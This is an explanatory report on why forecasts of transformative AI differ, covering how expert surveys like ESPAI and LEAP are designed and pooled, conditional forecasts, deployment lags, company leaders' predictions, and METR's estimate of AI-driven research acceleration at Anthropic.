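# Forecasting when transformative AI arrives: why academic and industry estimates differ, and how regulation and insurance change the date of deployment

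## What a forecast of AI's arrival can refer to

Forecasts of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) estimate either when machines will be able to do most of the mental work that people do or when that ability will change the economy. Governments consult these forecasts when setting policy, investors when allocating capital, and AI companies when planning research. Survey teams, expert panels, economists, company leaders and independent modellers publish dates that are decades apart.

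The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) repeatedly surveys AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and people in the industry. In April and May 2026 its experts gave a median date of 2050 for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can (Forecasting Research Institute, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). Six months later *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), written for the AI Futures Project, a group that models AI progress, forecast that AI good enough to replace a company's entire staff of human AI researchers would probably exist in 2027. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) found that the median economist surveyed expected substantial advances in AI by 2030 but American economic growth of only 2.5% a year, half a percentage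 point above the typical medium-run projection.

The three groups' forecasts differ partly because the groups disagree and partly because they were forecasting different events under different assumptions. A single headline figure leaves out most of what each group believes.

### Existence, deployment, effects

A useful way to separate the events comes from RAND, an American research organisation. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, divide the arrival of an AI capability into three stages. (Language models drafted most of their text, which the four researchers directed and checked.)

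The capability first exists when some system, probably inside the company that built it, can do the work. Outsiders may not know, and the company itself may be unsure, because laboratory tests measure narrow tasks better than they measure competence at a whole job. Deployment follows when people have built the capability into widely used products or their work routines. The effects on society come last, beginning when AI measurably changes productivity, employment, national security or relations between states on a large scale.

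Suppose an AI system could design the structure of an office building and check the calculations from start to finish. The capability would arrive on the day the system first did this in its developer's laboratory. Deployment would come when engineering firms routinely used it, and its effects would appear when statistics on building costs or engineers' jobs began to change.

Computer scientists mostly forecast when AI systems will exist, while economists mostly forecast when those systems will have effects. Sarma and colleagues imagine a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045. Both are right if AGI exists in 2030 but employers need until the mid-2040s to reorganise enough of their work around it to change the labour statistics. They disagree only if they also expect different delays between AGI's arrival and its effect on labour.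 If the researcher adds that offices will be empty by 2032, the economist rejects that second forecast, which is about adoption.

Karger and colleagues likewise write that any forecast of AI's economic effects is a joint forecast of what the systems will be able to do and how the technology will spread. They therefore told respondents that the survey's scenarios of AI progress described capabilities, not adoption, and that regulation, social norms or trouble fitting the systems into existing work could delay their use.

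The gaps between stages can be long or short. American factories took decades to gain much from electricity, whereas ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that very capable AI might shorten the gaps by helping to deploy itself. The stages remain distinct even if they follow each other quickly. Sorting forecasts by stage does not resolve every disagreement, because people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, still reach very different dates.

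### What the common terms mean

Five terms recur in the forecasts. The definition of AGI below is the one RAND Europe (2025) used in a study of Europe's readiness for AGI. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labour (FAOL) are survey terms. Their definitions below use the wording of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), which reports a survey of 2,778 AI researchers from the autumn of 2023. Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) is the AI Futures Project's term. "Transformative AI" comes from Holden Karnofsky, who defined it in 2016 for the funder Open Philanthropy.

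| Term | The event | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| AGI | AI matches or exceeds people at most economically useful cognitive work | Existence |
| HLMI | Unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | Existence |
| FAOL | For every occupation, someone could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than people | Existence |
| SAR | A company would rather have only automated researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI | Existence, inside one company |
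| Transformative AI | AI changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did | Effects |

No term in the table refers to deployment, the stage that approval rules and insurance affect most directly. Most forecasting methods likewise try to predict when a capability will exist, and few try to predict when it will be used.

LEAP's definition of AGI comes closest to filling this gap, and it is much stricter than RAND Europe's. The system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must also be commercially available and cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. A system that met every other condition but stayed inside the company that built it, for legal or other reasons, would count as AGI under RAND Europe's definition but not under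 LEAP's. The panelists were also forecasting the year in which more than half of them will agree that such a system exists, which could be some time after it first goes on sale.

Grace and colleagues required HLMI to perform every task, whereas an earlier survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom required only that it carry out most professions as well as a typical person.

Sarma and colleagues describe FAOL as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, but Grace and colleagues instructed their survey respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption" for both HLMI and FAOL. Grace and colleagues suspect that some people answered about adoption anyway, which might help to explain why the combined forecast reached a 50% chance of HLMI in 2047 and of FAOL only in 2116.

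SAR is by far the narrowest target because it concerns one occupation in one company. A reader could accept 2027 for SAR and still expect LEAP's AGI decades later. But Lifland and colleagues, the AI Futures Project's forecasters, also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. LEAP's experts give AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2039, even assuming it arrives this century. The two groups disagree about timing, since a requirement that the system be on sale at a tolerable price is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

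### Reading a date as a range

A forecaster who answers "2032" has usually considered many possible dates, some more likely than others, and reported one of them. The full set of dates, with a probability for each, is a probability distribution.

Suppose someone forecasts the invented engineering system by imagining ten equally likely futures. The system first exists in 2028 in one future, in 2029 in two, and in 2030, 2032, 2034, 2037, 2042 and 2060 in one each. In the tenth future it never exists. The median, the date by which the chance reaches 50%, is 2032, because the system exists by then in five of the ten futures. The 10th and 90th percentiles, the dates by which the chance reaches 10% and 90%, are 2028 and 2060. The mode, or most likely year, is 2029. The forecast has no average date, because one future has no date to average.

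Real distributions have the same lopsided shape, because a system that does not exist yet can arrive only a little sooner than expected but much later. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), published in August, gives forecasts for an "Automated Coder", an AI that the leading company would choose to keep over its human software engineers for coding. Eli Lifland's 10th percentile was June 2027, his median January 2030 and his 90th percentile October 2070. His median was about two and a half years after his 10th percentile but more than forty years before his 90th, so the median alone gives a poor idea of what he believed. Daniel Kokotajlo's 90th percentile was April 2030, so he saw a 90% chance of arrival by about the date when Lifland saw a 50% chance.

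Confusing these measures can make a forecast seem to have changed when it has not. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote a detailed scenario of superhuman AI. They later added a note explaining that 2027 had been their modal year and that their medians were somewhat later. Several newspapers reported that the forecast had moved later, but they were comparing the old mode with a newer median. The AI Futures Project corrected this in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*.

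Forecasts also differ in which futures they cover. An unconditional, or "all-things-considered", forecast covers every future the forecaster thinks possible, including disrupted ones. A conditional forecast covers only those in which a stated assumption holds. In the earlier example of ten futures, the four with dates from 2034 to 2060 might be late because governments have paused the training of large models. A forecaster who says "assuming no pause" excludes those four. The system exists by 2029 in three of the remaining six, so the median drops from 2032 to 2029 even though the forecaster's beliefs have not changed.

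Karger and colleagues asked the same people for both kinds of forecast. The median economist expected growth of 2.5% a year, all things considered, and 3.5% a year if AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030.

The 2027 date for SAR assumes "no substantial deliberate slowdown". In the same article, Lifland and colleagues call for such a slowdown, ideally an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. Anyone who accepts their models but thinks a pause is likely should expect a later date. The HLMI question included a milder assumption, that science continues "without major negative disruption", and the FAOL question had none.

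LEAP's median date of 2050 is conditional on a majority of the panel agreeing, at some point before 2100, that AGI exists. The median expert gives this an 80% chance. Multiplying by that figure roughly removes the condition, so the 50% chance by 2050 becomes 40% (0.8 × 0.5) and the 75% chance by 2065 becomes 60%. The unconditional median then falls in the late 2050s. This is only an approximation, because it combines medians that may belong to different panelists, but it does mean that the unconditional chance of AGI by 2050 is below 50%.

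### The deployment lag

Three terms connect a capability forecast to the use of AI in a particular kind of work. The capability date is when a system that can do the work first exists, even if only inside the company that built it. The deployment date is when that capability comes into ordinary use for that work. The deployment lag is the time between the two dates. It varies by use, so one model can have a lag of weeks for drafting letters and many years for designing buildings.

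An engineering firm that wants to hand its structural design to the invented system must first reorganise its work. It has to decide who checks the output, what the junior engineers will now do, and how the system will exchange files with architects and contractors. The firm may also need permission, for instance if the building authority accepts only drawings signed by a licensed engineer. Its insurer may refuse to cover a design that no person has checked, and few clients would hire a firm without cover against a collapse.

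The total lag depends on whether these parts run at the same time or one after another. Suppose reorganising takes three years, getting permission two and getting insurance one. A firm that can do all three at once faces a lag of three years, because reorganising takes the longest. Another firm faces a lag of six years if its insurer will not quote until the authority has approved the system, and it will not reorganise until it has cover. Halving the time for permission would shorten the second firm's lag by a year but would not change the first firm's.

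A pause on training powerful models would delay the capability date itself, whereas an approval rule lengthens the lag between that date and deployment. The forecast of SAR in 2027 assumes no pause, and it leaves out approval rules because a company can use an automated researcher internally without selling it.

Like the capability date, the lag is uncertain and has its own distribution. That distribution may include futures in which the system is never deployed, because the building authority never accepts an unsigned drawing, however good the system becomes.

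## How surveys of researchers and expert panels produce their dates

The 2047 date for HLMI comes from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), and the 2050 date for AGI from LEAP. Each organiser collects many people's judgements about a system that nobody has yet built and combines them into one distribution, rather than calculating a date from trends in computing power or test scores. The result depends heavily on whom the organisers ask, how they word the question and how they average the replies.

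### Who answers ESPAI

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, ran the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The survey invites researchers who have recently published at leading AI venues. Until 2023 it covered two conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. That year AI Impacts added three more conferences and a journal, and wrote individually to every author whose contact details it could find, about 20,000 people. About 15% took part, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods.

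This procedure finds people who know firsthand how AI systems work, but it does not select for forecasting skill. Grace and colleagues write that their respondents may lack that skill, as well as expertise in the non-technical factors that affect AI progress.

Since 85% of invitees did not reply, those who did might also hold unusual views. Researchers who expect AGI soon may be keener to answer than colleagues who find the subject silly. AI Impacts tried to limit this by describing the topic in the invitation only as "the future of AI progress", sending reminders and paying respondents about $50 each. It also looked up the backgrounds of many people who had not replied. Researchers with a first degree from Asia were only 84% as likely to answer as the average invitee, and those who did expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else. A more representative sample would therefore probably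 have given a slightly earlier date. Comparing backgrounds cannot show whether respondents held different views from non-respondents with the same background.

AI Impacts sends each respondent down a random path through its survey, so few see every question. This lets it ask more questions in the same time. In 2023, 1,714 people answered about HLMI and 774 about FAOL. Some totals are smaller mainly because fewer people saw those questions, since on average 96% of those who saw a question answered it.

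### From three answers to a date

Half the respondents estimated how many years it would take for the chance of HLMI to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half estimated the chance of HLMI within fixed periods, such as 10, 20 and 40 years. If respondents were perfectly consistent, both questions would produce the same forecast, but the two groups' raw answers differed, as Adamczewski (2024) shows in a reanalysis of the 2023 data, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* The table gives the median answer to each question.

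| What respondents had to supply | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| Years until the chance reaches 10%, 50% and 90% | 5, 20 and 50 years | 40, 70 and 100 years |
| Chance within a given period | 10% in 10 years, 30% in 20, 50% in 40 | 0% in 10 years, 2% in 20, 10% in 50 |

Respondents who were asked how many years it would take for HLMI to have a 50% chance of existing typically answered 20. Those who were asked for probabilities typically gave 30% at 20 years and 50% at 40 years. After AI Impacts fitted and pooled the answers, the first form of the question gave 17 years and the second gave 34. Earlier editions of the survey showed the same pattern. Grace and colleagues do not know which form is more accurate, so they weight both equally, and their date of 2047 is a compromise between roughly 2040 and 2057.

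AI Impacts fits a complete curve to each respondent's three points. It uses the gamma distribution, a lopsided curve that allows for very late dates. Two numbers determine the curve's shape, so it can pass exactly through two of a person's three points but usually not all three. For example, one respondent gave an event a 90% chance within 150 years, but the chance on the fitted curve was 99.98%. Adamczewski tried more flexible curves that pass through every point, which represented individuals better but hardly changed the pooled dates.

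The method of pooling matters more. Averaging the years would be useless because a few respondents gave enormous numbers, and the mean answer for a 50% chance of HLMI was 1,310 years. AI Impacts instead averages each respondent's probability of HLMI by a given calendar year, and repeats this for every year. The headline date is the year in which this average reaches 50%, which is not necessarily the year a typical researcher named.

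Suppose three researchers put the chance of HLMI by 2031 at 60%, 3% and 2%. The mean is about 22%, although two of the three think it very unlikely, and the median is 3%. For 2100 they give 100%, 99% and 10%, so the mean is 70% and the median 99%. When answers are pooled using the mean, one confident enthusiast can sharply raise the probability for early dates, and one confident sceptic can sharply lower it for later dates. The pooled HLMI curve for 2023 therefore reaches 20% in 2031 but 80% only in 2110. For FAOL, Adamczewski's rerun of the original method reaches 20% in 2051 and 80% in 2843, because a substantial minority of respondents gave full automation a low chance even many centuries ahead.

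One prominent recommendation in research on combining forecasts is to take the geometric mean of the odds, which gives more weight to differences between very small probabilities. The ordinary average of 1% and 10% is 5.5%, and lowering the 1% to 0.1% barely changes it. The geometric method gives 3.2% for the original pair and 1.0% for the altered one. The geometric method fails on ESPAI's data because in almost any year many of the fitted curves are practically at 0% or 100%, and a single zero makes the whole result zero. Adamczewski chose the median instead, but rated his confidence that this was an improvement as "very low".

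### How the dates have moved

The first three editions gave these dates for a 50% chance:

| Edition | Respondents | HLMI | FAOL | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

The HLMI date moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by 13 years in the fourteen months before the 2023 survey. OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 during those fourteen months. Each edition surveys a new group of respondents, so some of the change could come from who answered, but Grace and colleagues found that widening the pool from two venues to six had no notable effect on opinion.

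The pooled date for full automation of labor (FAOL) first moved 26 years later and then 48 years earlier. A pooled date so far ahead is sensitive to a few extreme answers, and the raw answers are steadier. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reports the first edition of the survey, gives a median of 100 years until a 50% chance of FAOL. The equivalent median in 2023 was 70 years.

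Forecasts for particular tasks shifted much less than the forecast for HLMI. For the 32 tasks included in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the expected date moved only one year earlier on average, and for eleven of them it moved later. Respondents already expected most of the tasks within about ten years, so there was less room for change. Even so, the researchers seem to have revised their long-term forecasts far more than their forecasts for the next few years. They also moved their forecast for the full automation of AI research 25 years earlier.

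AI Impacts ran the next edition of its survey in December 2024 and released it in 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, so early that year Sarma and colleagues were still citing 2047 as the latest figure from a large survey. In the rest of the title, AI Impacts sums up the new results as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". At least one forecast moved later. In 2023 respondents expected AI to need 27 years, until about 2050, to solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a $1 million prize. In the December 2024 survey the median was about 2054, according to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). In September 2026 OpenAI published its AI's solution to one of the Millennium problems.

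### Tasks and occupations

In each of the first three editions, respondents placed FAOL more than sixty years after HLMI, which is hard to reconcile with any consistent set of beliefs. An occupation is made up of tasks, so once unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do all the tasks in a surgeon's or truck driver's job, and FAOL should have arrived already or be close. AI Impacts assigns questions at random, so the gap can't be explained by more sceptical people receiving the occupation question. The comparison is therefore close to a controlled experiment on wording, and in 2023 the difference was 69 years.

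The questions differed in more than the choice between "task" and "occupation". Before they reached FAOL, respondents had to estimate when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They also had to name an occupation they expected to be among the last automated. Jobs in computing and mathematics were the most common choice, with 91 mentions, followed by the sciences with 77 and healthcare with 56. Thinking about hard cases first may have made full automation seem more remote. Some respondents may not have thought of physical work until they read the word "occupation", and others may have estimated when automation would be adopted.

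The HLMI question also differed in asking respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. The pooled chance of HLMI by 2047 was 50% with that assumption, while the pooled chance of FAOL by 2051 was about 20% without it. If the two terms describe the same event, and a disruption would prevent it, the assumption could explain the gap by itself only if respondents thought a disruption by mid-century was about 60% likely. A 40% chance of no disruption multiplied by 50% gives 20%. That would be a surprisingly pessimistic view for AI researchers to hold about science. Grace and colleagues say they do not know what accounts for the difference.

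People who quote the survey have to choose between its questions on high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL), and most have chosen HLMI. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) acknowledges that its headline figure was "biasedly not including" the FAOL answers. Adamczewski found that the HLMI results of the 2023 survey also received far more coverage than the FAOL results. A newspaper could have used the FAOL answers to report, just as accurately, that researchers did not expect machines to be able to do every job until the next century.

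His solution was to pool the answers to both questions. The combined curve gives a 20% chance of full automation by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. He advises against quoting the middle date alone and suggests saying that full automation will most likely become feasible between 2048 and 2103. He also recommends showing how much the experts disagree. The middle half of them put the chance of automation by 2048 anywhere from 1% to 60%, and by 2103 anywhere from 25% to 100%. The researchers may not realise how much they disagree. When AI Impacts asked 671 of them how far they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the timing of HLMI, 44% answered "not much" and only 10% "a lot".

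Pooling the answers makes it harder to choose the convenient question, but the combined curve describes an event that nobody was forecasting. If part of the gap arose because people asked about FAOL were thinking about adoption, the curve also mixes capability dates with deployment dates. HLMI is the better question for someone who wants a capability date. The FAOL answers are still useful evidence that respondents do not hold their HLMI dates very firmly, since another description of nearly the same event drew such different answers.

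### LEAP's panel and its AGI question

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the design of LEAP, a series of surveys that the Forecasting Research Institute began in the summer of 2025. Every month, the Institute asks the same panel new questions about what AI will be able to do, how widely people will use it and what effects it will have. It also surveys superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records in past forecasting tournaments, and a public sample of about 1,400, whom Wladawsky-Berger (2025) describes as especially engaged.

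Surveying the same people repeatedly shows whether their opinions have changed. In the first wave, the Institute asked how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040, using a ten-level scale by the statistician Nate Silver that puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. After nine months of rapid AI progress, it repeated the question in Wave 8, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the mean rose slightly, from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. About three-quarters of participants stayed within one level of their original answer.

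Wave 8 also included the AGI question that produced the median of 2050. Its definition is easier to meet than HLMI's because it leaves out physical work and allows the system to cost up to five times as much to run as equivalent human labour, whereas HLMI has to be cheaper than people. The system is compared with a 90th-percentile professional's performance in 2025, so the standard does not rise if people become better at their jobs. However, the definition also requires a commercially available product, which makes it harder to meet. Experts still gave a slightly later date than ESPAI's respondents had given for HLMI two and a half years earlier.

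Even the organisers can change their own question slightly when they describe it. A footnote to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary defines AGI as a commercial system that beats "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical tasks. That is a higher standard than the 90th percentile in the full definition.

The experts gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100, and their median year was 2050 if it does. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

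Multiplying the experts' conditional chances by 0.8 removes the condition and gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2039 and a 40% chance by 2050. Their unconditional median is the year when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, because 0.8 × 62.5% is 50%. Since 62.5% is halfway between the conditional chances of 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, linear interpolation puts the median at about 2057. For superforecasters, the same multiplication gives a 40% chance by 2047.

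Multiplying a panel's median probabilities does not generally give the median of its members' combined forecasts, and the error can be large. Suppose three panelists estimate the chance that AGI arrives before 2100 and, if it does, the chance that it arrives by 2050. Ana answers 100% and 10%, Ben 80% and 50%, and Carla 20% and 90%. The median answers are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But the panelists' individual forecasts imply chances of 10%, 40% and 18% that AGI arrives by 2050, with a median of 18%.

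The error disappears if Ana and Carla swap their views on timing. Ana's chance of AGI by 2050 is then 90%, Carla's is 2%, and the median is Ben's 40%. This arrangement is more plausible, because people who are sure AGI is coming usually expect it sooner. So 40% by 2050 and a median near 2057 are reasonable estimates, though confirming them would require the individual answers.

The same wave included forecasts of time horizon, a measure that the research organisation METR uses to rate AI systems. A system's time horizon is the length of software task it can complete at a stated success rate, where length is the time a human expert needs. The median expert gave a 50% chance that by 2030 some model would succeed at eight-hour tasks 80% of the time. Superforecasters said 2028 and the public said 2037. The experts therefore expect about twenty years between an AI that can complete most day-long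 programming tasks and one that the panel accepts as AGI. AI presumably needs some of that time to master occupations unlike programming. LEAP separately asked panelists what might enable or block AGI by 2040. The panel may also expect progress to be slower than it will be, since *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reported that the Institute's experts were substantially underestimating progress on a programming test.

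### Forecasting what the panel will say

No laboratory test or official statistic can establish that AGI has arrived, so LEAP has its own panel decide. Respondents must predict both how the technology will develop and how their fellow panelists will judge it.

Suppose a panelist expects a suitable system to go on sale in 2042, and expects the other panelists to argue for three years about whether it really handles 90% of a lawyer's tasks. She should answer 2045. The rule prevents her from using a private definition of AGI and gives the question a clear outcome, but it also means the forecast date includes the time needed to persuade a majority of experts. The date therefore can't be read directly as when the capability will arrive, or even when the product will launch.

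The Institute overlooked the rule when it published its first results. One question described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, outperforms every human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer. Panelists predicted what percentage of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that each scenario best matched what had happened. The experts' average for the rapid scenario was 23%. The Institute's online forum post *Introducing LEAP* reported this as a "23% chance" that the scenario would occur.

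The forum post *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) argues that the question asked for a share of votes but the report gave a probability. The two can differ greatly. One expert might feel sure that 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario and the rest something slower, so she sees almost no chance of rapid progress winning a majority. Another might see a 23% chance that AI changes everything and the whole panel votes "rapid", and a 77% chance that nobody does. His expected share is also 23%, so both experts give the same answer, and no calculation can recover a probability from the answers alone.

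The Institute accepted the point and changed the report. In the corrected sentence, which Wladawsky-Berger quotes, the average expert predicts that 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. New wording could not fix the critic's other complaint, that even the slow scenario described a great deal of progress and so people who expected very little had no suitable option.

The AGI question in Wave 8 avoids the mistake because respondents directly estimate the probability that more than half the panel will agree. The 80% is therefore a real probability, but it is the probability of that majority agreement.

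### The mix of respondents

ESPAI and LEAP both survey university researchers and people from industry, and their headline dates average over the two groups. Interviews give some idea of how the groups differ. In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) report on interviews with 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025, some from universities and others from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The academics were more sceptical than the company researchers that it would lead to explosive growth, though the sample is too small to show how large this difference is across the profession. The disagreement matters for timing because someone who expects AI to speed up its own development has a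 reason to expect AGI sooner.

A survey can also attract people who already expect early dates. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that forecasters in a voluntary online exercise in 2025 gave a median of 2030 for "human-level machine intelligence", 17 years earlier than ESPAI's 2047. The exercise appealed to people who enjoy forecasting AI. Both surveys abbreviate their term to HLMI, but the exercise's definition covered only cognitive tasks, while ESPAI's covers every task. Because the respondents and the definition both differed, the comparison cannot show how much of the gap comes from either.

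## How company leaders and trend models reach earlier dates

The heads of the leading AI companies expect very capable AI within a few years, as do independent modellers who extrapolate from measurements of recent progress. Most of them rely on the argument that AI is beginning to do AI research and will therefore speed up its own development. The academics interviewed by Field and colleagues tended to doubt this argument.

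### What company leaders forecast

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, defines "powerful AI" as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and can work by itself on tasks lasting days or weeks. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay, he wrote that it could be only one or two years away but might take considerably longer. He was giving an early date he finds plausible rather than a median estimate.

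In May 2026, his co-founder Jack Clark put the chance "that recursive self-improvement will occur by the end of 2028" at 60%, according to the financial news service Futunn. Recursive self-improvement means AI building better AI, which then builds better AI still.

OpenAI's date is a target. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company wanted an AI that could work like a research intern by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. He added that OpenAI might fail completely. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI reported that it had built the intern and was still aiming for March 2028. It gave no probability of meeting that target, so the date cannot be compared directly with Clark's 60%.

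Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, is more cautious. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, he repeated his earlier estimate of a 50% chance that AI will have all human cognitive abilities by the end of the decade. He argued that coding and mathematics are easier to automate than natural science because a computer can check the answers, whereas testing a scientific hypothesis may require a laboratory experiment.

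Some of these forecasts are compatible. Amodei's early date and Hassabis's even odds could come from the same probability distribution, one that begins in 2027 and reaches its median around 2030. OpenAI could have its automated researcher in March 2028 without AGI, if that system were much worse at law or chemistry than at AI research. Hassabis seems to differ from his rivals mainly over how quickly success in coding will carry over to other fields.

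Companies that raise money on the promise of AGI have a reason to name early dates. That incentive has explained Amodei's forecasts less well since September 2026, when he called on the industry to slow down because AI was increasingly building its own successors (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). The AI Futures Project gives a little weight to what company insiders expect. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) argue that if nobody at the AI companies thought they could automate coding by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt it, so the fact that some insiders do expect it is some evidence in its favor.

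### How AI could speed up AI research

An AI researcher decides what to try, writes the code, runs the experiment on the company's chips and interprets the results. Suppose coding takes half of a project's time and AI makes it ten times faster. The rest takes as long as before, so the project still needs 55% of its old time, and research goes only 1.8 times as fast.

Even a modest speed-up could compound. If a company takes twelve months to develop its first model, and each model lets its researchers work 1.3 times as fast as the one before, the second model takes about nine months, the third seven and the fourth five and a half. The company has its fourth model after 34 months instead of 48. But research also tends to get harder as people use up the easy ideas. If each advance is 1.3 times as hard to find as the last, the two effects cancel and every model takes twelve months. The early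 forecasts therefore depend on AI's contribution growing faster than the difficulty of the research.

AI already does much of the coding at Anthropic, where the typical engineer merges eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude now writes more than 80 percent of its merged code*. On the company's hardest and vaguest coding tasks, Claude models succeeded 76% of the time in May 2026, up from 26% six months earlier. Anthropic also tests how much each new model can speed up training code. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the speed in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made the code about 52 times faster in April 2026.

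Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that the eightfold increase in code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts lines of code and ignores their quality. In an internal survey in April 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated on average that AI made them about four times as productive. According to Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, this would literally mean that the company would do just as well without any AI tools if every technical employee worked four times as fast, including in meetings. The article calls this equivalence very unlikely.

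OpenAI has published more direct evidence, based on the work its researchers give to AI agents. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates that in October the agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. The median researcher was using $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices.

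The success rate doubled in seven months, which is fast. But a month after OpenAI announced that it had an automated research intern, the agents still failed at more than half of these tasks, none of which was longer than a morning's work. An agent that needs help with half of its tasks may still be useful as an intern, but a company that wanted to replace all its human researchers would need far greater reliability on much longer projects.

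### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Outsiders can rarely see how much AI is speeding up a company's research. In 2026 Anthropic let METR, which measures time horizons, study this from inside. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

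METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was very unsure of the number and would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. The conclusion applies only to well-specified tasks. AP (2026) left out this limit when it reported that Anthropic is developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year ago.

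The estimate comes mainly from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests into one score. Anthropic's best models gained about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 a year since then, according to a METR chart in 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news article. The later rate is 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

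That interval does not cover every source of uncertainty. When METR repeated the calculation with different assumptions, such as how hard the test questions are, its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. When it included models from all developers, progress was only 1.4 times as fast as before. METR suggests two explanations for the gap: the scores may have understated how good Anthropic's earlier models were, or Anthropic may tune its models to the tests less than its competitors do. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could instead see a single jump with Mythos Preview and no lasting change of pace.

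According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR's researchers were confident that the acceleration was not caused by faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models. They guessed that AI's help accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. They also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

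The 80% applies to the increase in speed, which is 0.9 when progress is 1.9 times as fast as before. Since 80% of 0.9 is 0.72, AI's help alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast as before. The same calculation gives 1.3 for the all-developer figure of 1.4, and less than 1.1 for the lowest of METR's alternative estimates. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, so METR's main estimate would surprise him greatly, and the all-developer estimate hardly at all. But the lower all-developer estimate does not rule out a 1.7-fold speed-up at Anthropic, because competitors may actually be moving more slowly, and one company is enough for SAR.

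Computing power could still explain more of the acceleration than METR thinks. Companies use chips to test ideas as well as to train their final models. Tadepalli (2026), who had earlier written an explainer largely endorsing METR's findings, argues in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* that growth in this experimental compute is a likely driver. If he is right, Anthropic's researchers are getting more done partly because they can run more experiments, and AI accounts for less than 80% of the acceleration.

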